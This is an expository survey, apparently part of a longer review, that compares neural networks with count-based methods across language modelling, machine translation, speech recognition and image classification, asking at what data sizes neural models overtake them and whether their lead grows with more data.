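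The older method kept improving as it was given more text, whereas its curve goes flat in Andrew Ng's sketch. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), a history of that period, reports that translation scores rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In a 2005 talk, Franz Och of Google showed scores still rising at more than a trillion words.

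Phrase-count models improve with a larger table of counts as well as with more text. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reports that perplexity fell from 190 with 15 million n-grams of up to three words to 132 with 7.7 billion, and to 108 with 12.7 billion n-grams of up to five words. Developers often deleted most of the table to save memory, so beating a trimmed model did not show that a network could beat the best phrase-count model.

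### The same text for both methods

In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues created a public test on which every method learns from the same text. They cut 2.9 billion words of English to about 0.8 billion by removing duplicate sentences, and held some of the remaining text out for testing. They also shuffled the sentences so that no model can use the preceding sentence as a clue. This removes one advantage that a network might have on ordinary text.

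The table shows results for single models. The 8-word Kneser-Ney result comes from *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), and the last three come from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016). Plain recurrent networks are simpler forerunners of the LSTM.

| Model | Type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
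| Stupid Backoff, up to 5 words | counts | 87.9 |
| Kneser-Ney, up to 5 words | counts | 67.6 |
| Kneser-Ney, up to 8 words | counts | 62.9 |
| Phrases with gaps (2015) | counts | 52.9 |
| Plain recurrent network (2015) | neural | 68.3 |
| Recurrent network with phrase features (2013) | mixed | 51.3 |
| Small LSTM | neural | 54.1 |
| Larger LSTM | neural | 43.7 |
| Best single LSTM | neural | 30.0 |

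In 2015 a plain recurrent network trained on 0.8 billion words still did slightly worse than a 5-gram model. A year later the best LSTM had less than half the 5-gram model's perplexity, which means it gave the correct word 2.25 times as much probability on average (a geometric mean). The LSTM also beat the strongest count-based model, which stores phrases with gaps in them, even though the LSTM had about 1 billion parameters and the count-based model had 33 billion.

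The text had not changed, so the improvement came from the networks and their training. Enlarging the LSTM's memory from 512 units to 2,048 lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7. Dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, lowered it from 37.9 to 32.2 for a network with 8,192 units. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network of comparable size was about 5 points worse than the LSTM, so the LSTM's design explains only part of the difference from earlier networks.

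Adding phrase counts to neural networks still helped a little. An average of ten LSTMs reached a perplexity of 26.1. Adding the 5-gram model lowered it to 25.1, and adding the gapped-phrase model instead lowered it to 23.7. Chelba and colleagues had seen a larger gain in 2013, when combining their best network with other models lowered perplexity from 51.3 to 43.8.

The networks needed far more computation. The 5-gram model took three hours to train on 100 ordinary processors, while the best LSTM took three weeks on 32 graphics processors. A billion words was a medium-sized dataset for counting phrases but a very large one for a neural network at the time.

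### Why counts fall behind

The basic difficulty is the number of possible word sequences. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) point out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 sequences of ten words. Most of these are nonsense, so the figure overstates the problem, but the difficulty remains even with a much lower estimate.

Suppose real text leaves only 30 equally likely choices for each word, in line with the best LSTM's perplexity of 30. There are then 30^10 ways to continue a sentence by ten words, or about 6 × 10^14, over 100 times the number of words in a five-trillion-word collection. Each extra word of context requires about 30 times as much text to cover, so going from a billion words to five trillion would lengthen the context a counting model can use by only about 2.5 words.

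Measurements on the One Billion Word text show the same limit. Kneser-Ney's perplexity fell from 67.6 with 5-word phrases to 64.3 with 6-word phrases, 63.2 with 7 and 62.9 with 8. Longer phrases seldom match, though they are more informative when they do.

A counting model also treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so text about one gives it no information about the other. Bengio and colleagues addressed this in three steps:

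- They represented each word by a list of numbers, between 30 and 100 of them in their experiments.
- A neural network took the lists for the preceding words and computed a probability for every possible next word.
- Training adjusted the lists and the network together, so that words used in similar ways ended up with similar numbers.

A small change in the inputs changes the network's output only slightly. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", even if no phrase from the second sentence appeared in the training data. Each training sentence improves predictions for many similar sentences. The number of parameters grows only linearly with vocabulary size and context length.

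If the network does better because it shares information between similar words, its advantage should be largest on rare words, where counts are scarcest. Jozefowicz and colleagues sorted the test words into 25 groups by frequency, and their LSTM beat the 5-gram model in every group, with the largest margin on rare words.

### Counting phrases of any length

The n-gram models in these comparisons used short contexts and were trained on little text by later standards. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed five trillion tokens and let the model use the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the collection.

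A table of all such phrases would be impossibly large, so they used a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the tokens that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the count can be calculated from the positions of the first and last in the list. Building the list for 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine. Looking up a count takes about 20 milliseconds, however long the phrase is.

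With 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, this model correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in held-out documents, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Accuracy rose above 75% where at least 15 preceding tokens matched text in the collection, but matches that long were unusual, and the median was six tokens.

The model still gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity on its own would be infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how a neural model's perplexity changes when its probabilities are replaced by a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. The table shows perplexities on the Pile's test set for Llama 2, a family of transformers from Meta.

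| Neural model | Alone | With counts from 360 billion tokens | With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

The 13-billion-parameter model with the larger set of counts did better than the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Access to extra text explains only some of the benefit. GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had already trained on the Pile, yet adding counts from the Pile lowered its perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85. For a related model with 125 million parameters, also trained on the Pile, perplexity fell from 14.08 to 10.79. The counts helped GPT-J less than the smaller model, in both absolute and percentage terms.

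These gains probably overstate how much counts help on new text. Liu and colleagues removed a document from the indexed text only if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the test data, so shorter copied passages could remain. They therefore also tested the 13-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after the indexed text was collected. The same simple averaging lowered perplexity from 5.49 to 5.21 in the best of five months and made no difference in the worst. Gains were larger, though still uneven, when a random forest set the weight of the counts for each token. In early trials of text generation, the combined model sometimes strayed off topic because the counts gave high probability to irrelevant words.

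### Does the network's lead grow with more text?

For next-word prediction, claim (a), that the neural model wins above some dataset size, is well supported. The network clearly outperformed a strong n-gram model trained on the same 0.8 billion words, so the crossing point is at most that size. In 2003, a network built by Bengio and colleagues had already beaten the best n-gram model on just 800,000 words, with a perplexity of 276 against 312.

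Limited computing power therefore held neural networks back more than a shortage of text did. Bengio and colleagues needed three weeks on 40 processors to train a network on 14 million words of news. Four years later, Google was counting phrases in about 140,000 times as much text. Counting could remain the practical choice because it could use all that text, even if a network learned more from each word.

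The evidence for claim (b), that the lead keeps growing with the data, is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues averaged their network's predictions with those of a 3-gram model. The best n-gram model's perplexity was 24% higher than this combination's with 800,000 words of training text, but only 7% higher with 14 million. However, the two texts had different vocabularies. The run on the larger text also made only five passes and showed no sign of overfitting, so a longer run or a larger network might have kept more of the lead.

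At 0.8 billion words, results ranged from a narrow loss for the plain recurrent network to a large win for the best LSTM, so the size of the lead depended heavily on the network and its training, even on the same text. None of these experiments gave both methods more text while also enlarging the network to suit. Phrase counts need thirty times as much text for each extra word of context, which is a good reason to expect the lead to grow under those conditions, but this argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on measured learning curves for the two methods.

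## Machine translation

The translation systems that neural networks replaced also relied heavily on phrase counts. These systems learned mainly from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with human translations, which is much scarcer than text in a single language. Translation was therefore an early test of whether neural networks need more data than older methods, and two studies measured learning curves for both.

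### Phrase tables and neural translators

Phrase-based translation, the standard method until about 2016, learns in three steps:

- A program estimates which words in each sentence correspond to which words in its translation.
- From these links it collects pairs of short phrases, such as "strategy to counter" and "estrategia para contrarrestar", and records how often they occur together.
- An n-gram model counts phrases in the target language, so that the system can prefer natural wording.

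To translate a sentence, the system divides it into phrases it has translations for, tries different translations and orders, and picks the combination with the highest weighted sum of scores. The n-gram model needs only text in the target language, so it can be trained on far more text than is available for learning phrase pairs.

The neural translators in the two studies connect an encoder network, which turns the input sentence into lists of numbers, to a decoder network, which produces the translation one token at a time. Before each token, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. Each token can therefore depend on the whole input sentence and all of the translation so far, whereas a phrase-based system works with a few words at a time.

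### How BLEU scores a translation

Both studies use BLEU, which measures how closely a system's output matches a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of the output's words that also occur in the human translation, and p2, p3 and p4 are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the human translation and c is the length of the output.

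Suppose the human translation is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and a system outputs the same sentence without "on". All seven of the system's words match, as do five of its six two-word sequences, four of its five three-word sequences and three of its four four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.5, and its fourth root is 0.84. The penalty for being one word short lowers this by 13% to 0.73, which is a BLEU score of 73.

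"On Monday the panel passed the new budget" is also a good translation, but on its own it would score 0, because it shares no four-word sequence with the human version. Researchers therefore add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score. Scores from different test sets are not comparable.

### Fifteen, 24 or over 100 million words

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural and phrase-based systems on English-to-Spanish news translation. They started with parallel text containing 385.7 million English words and halved it ten times, down to 0.4 million. At each size they trained one system of each kind with common software packages, mostly on default settings. They also trained phrase-based systems whose n-gram model was trained on about two billion extra words of Spanish.

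| Parallel text (English words) | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

With the least data, the neural system produced fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the input. It turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. When it was trained on 6 million words, its output meant "Syrian strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", and with 12 million it translated the sentence correctly.

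Three figures circulate for how much training data the neural system needed to overtake the phrase-based one in this experiment. The caption of Koehn and Knowles's chart gives about 15 million words. That must be an estimate from where the lines cross, since they trained systems on 12.1 and 24.1 million words but on nothing in between. The second figure, 24 million, is the size at which their reported scores show the neural system ahead. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang later cited the same chart as showing that the neural system needed more than 100 million words. They don't explain the figure, but it probably refers to the phrase-based system with extra Spanish text. The neural system led that system by only 0.7 points even on the full dataset, so it must have needed much more data to overtake it.

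The extra Spanish text raised the phrase-based score by 2.0 points. The same system had gained an average of 0.9 points per doubling over the last four doublings of the parallel text, so adding the Spanish helped about as much as quadrupling the parallel text. The neural system did not train on the extra Spanish. The fairer figure is 15 million if the comparison should hold the data equal, or 100 million if the older method should be allowed to use text that was plentiful and easy to get.

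### Text on an unfamiliar subject

Koehn and Knowles also tested how well each method translated text unlike its training data. They trained a neural and a phrase-based German-to-English system on each of five very different collections, and another pair on all five combined, about 160 million words. Each pair of scores in the table lists the neural system first.

| Subject | Training words on the subject | Trained on that subject only | Trained on all five |
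|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 18.1 million | 31.1 / 34.4 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| Medicine | 14.3 million | 39.4 / 43.5 | 45.1 / 42.2 |
| Software | 3.0 million | 42.1 / 39.8 | 35.3 / 44.7 |
| Koran | 9.8 million | 15.9 / 18.8 | 17.9 / 17.9 |
| Subtitles | 114.4 million | 25.9 / 22.1 | 26.4 / 20.8 |

Single-subject systems of both types did badly on the other four subjects, but the phrase-based system scored higher than the neural one in 17 of the 20 combinations. For example, a neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 on law, compared with 10.2 for the phrase-based one.

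The two methods also failed in different ways. A neural system trained on software text translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls". A phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", leaving the words it didn't know in German. A reader can see that this translation has failed, but can't tell from a fluent translation alone that its meaning is wrong.

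These results suggest that no single crossing point applies to every subject. The neural system was ahead with 3 million words of software text but behind with 18 million words of law. Sentence length may be part of the reason, since the neural system did better on the two collections with the shortest sentences, which averaged eight or nine words. In a separate test on Spanish, Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation fell behind on sentences of 60 or more tokens, and that its output was too short on the longest ones.

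Adding data on other subjects could even hurt neural translation. Training on all five collections lowered the neural score on software from 42.1 to 35.3, while the phrase-based score rose from 39.8 to 44.7. About 70% of the combined text was subtitles. A network trained on ten times as much text as the supposed crossing point could therefore still lose to a phrase-based system by a wide margin if little of that text resembled what it had to translate.

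### Moving the crossing without new data

Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that neural systems had done worse than phrase-based ones on small datasets largely because researchers had trained them with settings meant for large datasets. They used German-to-English translations of TED talks, with 159,000 sentence pairs and 3.2 million English words, and halved this collection five times, down to 5,000 pairs and 100,000 words. They trained both kinds of system on the same parallel text and gave the phrase-based system no extra English for its n-gram model.

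They began with a network similar to Koehn and Knowles's and improved it step by step. Each row after the second adds a change to the network in the row above.

| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Untuned network | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| Newer design and training methods | 7.20 | 31.93 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 12.10 | |
| Smaller batches | 12.40 | 31.97 |
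| Heavier dropout | 15.87 | 33.60 |
| Other tuning | 16.57 | 32.80 |

The first group of changes, worth 7.2 points on the smallest dataset, included a deeper network and moderate dropout (randomly switching off connections). These were already common practice in 2019 and helped almost as much on the full dataset. The later steps adapted the network to scarce data:

- **Smaller vocabulary (4.9 points).** Neural translators divide rare words into pieces. With about 14,000 different pieces and only 100,000 words of text, many pieces occur too seldom for the network to learn what they mean. Sennrich and Zhang split every piece that occurred fewer than ten times into smaller ones, which left about 2,000 pieces with more examples of each.
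- **Smaller batches (0.3 points).** Reducing the batch from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 lets the network adjust its parameters four times as often in each pass through the data.
- **Heavier dropout (3.5 points).** They dropped 30% of words at random and raised the rate for other parts of the network to 50%. This makes it harder for the network to memorise a small set of sentences.
- **Other tuning (0.7 points).** This covered the learning rate, the number of layers and label smoothing, which discourages the network from giving any single word a probability close to 1.

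They also tried adding a small extra network that links each output word more directly to the matching input words. This raised the score by 0.6 points when they added it after changing the batch size, but it didn't help once they had tuned everything else.

The best settings depended on the amount of data. The last round of tuning improved the score on 100,000 words but lowered it on 3.2 million. Viering and Loog warn about this problem with tuning a method only once.

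With the settings for the smallest dataset, the network beat the phrase-based system at every size tested. The crossing point is therefore below 100,000 words, compared with about 15 million in Koehn and Knowles's experiment. Part of this more than hundredfold shift could come from the different language pair and test set. A stricter comparison uses only the German data, where the untuned network was still behind at 3.2 million words and the tuned one was ahead at 100,000. The changes therefore moved the crossing point at least 32-fold without new data, more than the fourteenfold shift in the invented example of two error curves.

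The settings also worked for Korean. On a Korean-to-English dataset with 2.3 million English words, the phrase-based system scored 6.57, the untuned network 2.93 and the tuned network 10.37. Sennrich and Zhang did not search for new settings for Korean, so the improvement did not come from fitting the network to one test.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the neural system's win at 100,000 words. First, it led by only 0.7 points, and scores varied by about 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs. Second, it was compared with a plain phrase-based system. Koehn and Knowles note that other statistical systems, which build translations from grammatical structures or from phrases nested inside one another, had done better than plain phrase-based ones on German to English, so one of those might still have won on the smallest dataset.

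A large supply of text in the target language no longer favours the older method either. Sennrich and Zhang point out that networks can use it too, for example through back-translation. In back-translation, developers train a second system to translate in the reverse direction, run it on that text, and add the resulting sentence pairs to the training data.

Translation offers better evidence on claim (b), that the network's lead grows with the data, than next-word prediction does. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, when both methods had the same text, the lead grew from 1.0 BLEU point at 24.1 million words to 2.7 at 385.7 million. In Sennrich and Zhang's experiment, with the same settings throughout, it grew from 0.7 points at 100,000 words to 6.2 at 3.2 million. BLEU is unlikely to have favoured the network, since Sennrich and Zhang set the phrase-based system's weights to maximise BLEU.

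### General language models as translators

Neural systems have now replaced phrase-based ones for languages with plenty of text. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's best-known annual competition. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes 36 teams' entries and 24 other systems that the organisers added for comparison. Nearly all the entries used large language models, and none of the teams that described a method used phrase-based translation.

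People judged the best systems' output for 16 language pairs. In most cases they marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The organisers had picked difficult passages for several kinds of text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, ranked first or tied for first among the automatic systems in 14 of the 16 pairs, although the organisers had given it only an instruction to translate, with no examples. It matched or beat the professional human translation in ten pairs.

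The table gives results for translation from English into eight languages. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because different people gave them.

| Into | Best automatic system | Its score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
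| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Beating the human translation is a weaker result than it may appear, because the translators were professionals but their work did not go through the checks that a sworn translation or a published novel would. The judges' own tastes may also have affected the scores. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents and found that the official scores might have been too low for the human translation, though it was still clearly worse than Gemini's.

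The competition also shows that automatic scores can mislead. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this was because its training had rewarded high scores on similar automatic measures. It was still the best of the small open models.

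*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that the top systems have mostly "solved" a widely used test from 2024 and that the new WMT test is significantly harder. It also reports that earlier automatic measures no longer track human judgment well, and uses a strong language model as the judge instead.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the year's systems with such an automatic judge. GPT 5.5 and two competition entries, Wayfinder and Lumen, were consistently near the top, while small open models were near the bottom. Translations that people made by correcting a draft did best, with an average rank of 1.3, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The gap might reflect a real difference in quality or the automatic judge's bias toward polished text, and the paper leaves that question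 to the official human evaluation.

These general models were pretrained on vast amounts of ordinary text in many languages, so their success doesn't show how the two methods would compare on equal data.

### Languages with little text

Results for less widely written languages are uneven. Gemini's translations into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with little text online, scored slightly higher than the human ones. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and shares its script, so a model may be able to reuse much of what it has learned from Hindi. In Icelandic, the best system scored about ten points below the human translation.

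Kocmi and colleagues describe machine translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, as largely unusable. Systems often produced Swahili instead, which is from a different language family. But the human translation also scored below 10, and the Maasai judges agreed with one another less than those for any other language with a reported agreement figure. The scores are therefore too unreliable to show how far the systems are from a competent human translator. Output in the wrong variety was also a problem for Egyptian Arabic, though on a smaller scale, as systems tended to drift into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety.

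For 2026 the organisers added several languages with even less text, including Ladin and Ligurian, spoken mainly in northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia and Finland (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Some researchers turned to knowledge that people had already written down. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system for Northern Sámi and English built by combining dictionaries and translating rules, and another, Grammatist, that gives a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. A dictionary entry can supply the meaning of a word that a network might otherwise need many sentences to learn.

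## Speech and image recognition

Neural networks overtook older methods in speech and image recognition around 2012, a few years before they did in translation. In the best-known comparisons, both kinds of system trained on the same recordings or photographs, so the networks did not win by having more data. Later networks with much less built-in structure needed far more data.

### How speech recognition worked before

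Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, brought together results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The rival was a system that specialists had refined for almost four decades. It works in four steps:

- A program cuts the recording into short slices, called frames, and reduces each one to a few dozen numbers that describe its mix of frequencies.
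- A hidden Markov model represents each speech sound as a chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. At each frame the model either stays in the same state or moves to the next, so one chain fits both a drawn-out vowel and a clipped one.
- A Gaussian mixture gives the probability that a state would produce a particular frame. It is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves: p(frame | state) = w1 × N1(frame) + w2 × N2(frame) + …
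- A pronunciation dictionary and an n-gram model steer the search towards real words in likely orders.

A sound changes with its neighbours, so these systems have separate states for the same sound in different contexts. One system for telephone speech had 9,304 states with 40 curves each.

Researchers score speech recognition systems by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system writes "turn of the light", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

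### Replacing one part with a network

The first successful deep networks for speech recognition replaced only the Gaussian mixtures and kept the hidden Markov model, a combination researchers call a hybrid. A typical network took 11 neighbouring frames of audio and gave a probability for every state of the hidden Markov model.

The hidden Markov model needs the probability of a frame given a state, but the network gives the probability of a state given a frame. Dividing the network's probability for each state by how common that state is gives a score the hidden Markov model can use. Suppose that, for one frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and a vowel state 0.02. If silence makes up 20% of the training frames and the vowel state 0.1%, their scores are 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and 0.02/0.001 = 20. The frame fits the vowel state better, even though the network gave silence the higher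 probability.

The table shows the error rates that Hinton and colleagues collected for five tasks. These are word error rates except for Bing, where they are the share of sentences with any error.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
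| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0%, with much more data | 12.3% |

On Switchboard, the neural network made about a third fewer errors than the older method when both were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. An older system trained on 2,000 hours had an error rate of 18.6%, almost the same as the network's. That system also adapted to each speaker and processed the speech several times, which the network did not, so the comparison probably understates how much extra data the older method needed. On a second test set, the network had a lower error rate than the 2,000-hour system, 16.1% against 17.1%.

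These results show that neural networks can beat other methods even when data is limited. On the Bing task, the networks were already ahead with 24 hours of training data, and Hinton and colleagues listed needing less data as one of the networks' advantages.

Not every network beat the Gaussian mixtures, though. On Switchboard, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) and a single frame as input did worse, with an error rate of 29.4%. Adding the ten neighbouring frames lowered this to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers, with about the same number of parameters, lowered it to 19.6%. Most of the remaining gain came from better training labels, which identify the sound, and the part of that sound, each frame belongs to. The older system had supplied the first set of labels, so the network still depended on it.

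The choice of inputs could also determine which method made fewer errors. On TIMIT, a small dataset for recognising individual speech sounds, the best Gaussian-mixture system had an error rate of 21.7%, and a neural network had 22.4% with inputs designed for Gaussian mixtures. With less processed inputs, which suit Gaussian mixtures poorly, a network had 20.7%.

These results offer little evidence for claim (b), that the lead grows with data. The lead does not rise steadily with the number of hours across the five tasks, but the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. Researchers working on broadcast news made a cleaner comparison by using a network's output as input to a Gaussian-mixture system. With 50 hours of speech, this lowered the error from 18.8% to 17.5%. With 430 hours, it lowered the error from 16.0% to 15.5%, a smaller reduction both in percentage points and as a proportion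 of the error. This comparison has limits too, because a larger network might have gained more from the extra speech, and the final system was still partly a Gaussian mixture.

By 2014, deep networks were a central part of nearly all leading speech recognisers, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014).

### Networks that do the whole job

A hybrid system keeps much built-in structure, including the chain of states and usually a pronunciation dictionary. Fully neural, or end-to-end, systems learn to turn sound directly into text. They are simpler to build for a new language but have more to learn.

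*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes such a system, built at Baidu. The researchers included Andrew Ng, whose sketch of learning curves made the case for more data widely known. For each short stretch of sound, or frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "c c blank a blank t t" becomes "cat". Many sequences produce the same text, and training raises the combined probability of those that produce the correct one, so individual frames don't need labels. A separate language model still helps choose the words.

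"Deep Speech 2" trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random portions of about 12,000 hours of English speech, most of which belonged to Baidu.

| Hours of speech | Word error, ordinary recordings | Word error, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues summarised the trend as about 40% fewer errors for every tenfold increase in data. On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%. They did not train a hybrid system on the same portions of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much data it would take for one system to overtake the other.

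Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, using LibriSpeech, a public collection of 960 hours of English audiobooks. Their fully neural system used an encoder, a decoder and attention, like the early neural translators. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the word error rate on clear recordings and the second is the rate on harder ones.

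| System | 100 hours | 960 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with a 4-gram model | 5.8% / 18.6% | 4.4% / 10.0% |
| Fully neural, no language model | 14.7% / 40.8% | 4.8% / 15.4% |

With 100 hours of training data, the fully neural system made about two and a half times as many errors on clear speech as the hybrid, but with 960 hours it made only 9% more. The additional data therefore made up for some of the structure built into the hybrid. The hybrid also used a 4-gram model trained on extra text, so only part of the gap in the table came from its design. When both systems had strong neural language models and all 960 hours, the hybrid still did better, with error rates of 2.3% on clear speech and 5.0% on harder speech, compared with 2.8% and 9.3% for the fully neural system.

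Better training closed much of that gap without any new recordings. Lüscher and colleagues cite another team's fully neural system, which used a data augmentation method called SpecAugment to train on altered copies of the same speech. Its error rates were 2.5% and 5.8%. Without augmentation, the crossing point for these designs was above 960 hours. With it, the hybrid's lead was small enough that the crossing point may not have been far off. As with the translation systems that Sennrich and Zhang tuned, a better training method brought much of the improvement that more data might have brought.

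### Hundreds of thousands of hours

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) used much more data in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. At OpenAI, they trained a transformer called Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with matching transcripts. The transcripts varied in quality, and the researchers filtered out many that other speech recognisers had produced. To measure the effect of data, they trained networks of the same size, 769 million parameters, on different amounts of the collection. The hours in the table include all languages.

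| Hours of speech | Word error, English | Word error, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first fourfold increase in training data more than halved the English error rate, while the last, 12.5-fold increase lowered it by only a tenth. Radford and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from the full collection, or speech recognition may be approaching the point where more data stops helping. The second is plausible for English, since professional transcribers did only a fraction of a percentage point better than the best Whisper model on 25 test recordings. Whisper had more room to improve in other languages. A comparison across languages suggested that the error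 rate halves for every 16-fold increase in training speech in that language.

The variety of the recordings mattered as well as their number. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a network whose labelled examples came from LibriSpeech, both had an error rate of 2.7% on clear LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other test sets, which included meetings, telephone calls and regional accents, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. A test that resembles one network's training data can therefore hide most of the benefit of training another on more varied recordings. Part of the gap may come from the rules for standardising spelling and punctuation before scoring, which the researchers developed while looking at Whisper's output.

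*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review, takes Whisper as evidence that large and varied data can substitute for carefully curated data and complex training objectives. But the Whisper experiments didn't include a hybrid trained on the same 680,000 hours, so they don't show how much the older structure would still have helped. Researchers also still use hybrids. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025), for example, combines one with three fully neural designs.

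### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. All entrants had the same 1.2 million training images.

Most of the leading rivals worked in three steps. They described small patches of the image with hand-designed measurements, such as the directions in which brightness changes. They then summarised the patches in one long list of numbers, often using Gaussian mixtures, which speech recognisers also used. Finally, a linear classifier used weighted sums of those numbers to choose the category.

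Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto built the winning network, later known as AlexNet. It worked directly on the colours of the pixels and was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The table gives each leading team's lowest error rate with the supplied training images, from ImageNet's official results.

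| Team | Method | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | convolutional network | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | designed measurements | 26.2% |
| Oxford | designed measurements | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | designed measurements | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | designed measurements | 29.6% |

The often-quoted 15.3% for the network comes from an entry that also trained on additional ImageNet pictures. On equal data, the network led the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points, and the entry with extra pictures did only 1.1 points better. The four rivals were within 3.4 points of one another, which suggests that the network's lead did not come from one badly tuned competitor. In ImageNet's own analysis, the network beat the runner-up in nearly all categories.

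The contest supports claim (a) for images and suggests that neural models overtake other methods at 1.2 million pictures or fewer. Because it used only one dataset size, it can't show whether their lead grows with more data.

### From one million to 300 million images

For the next five years, researchers mostly kept training on about a million images while their networks grew. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of training on 300 million images from a Google collection. A program had labelled the images, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues pretrained a 101-layer convolutional network on these images and then continued its training on ImageNet.

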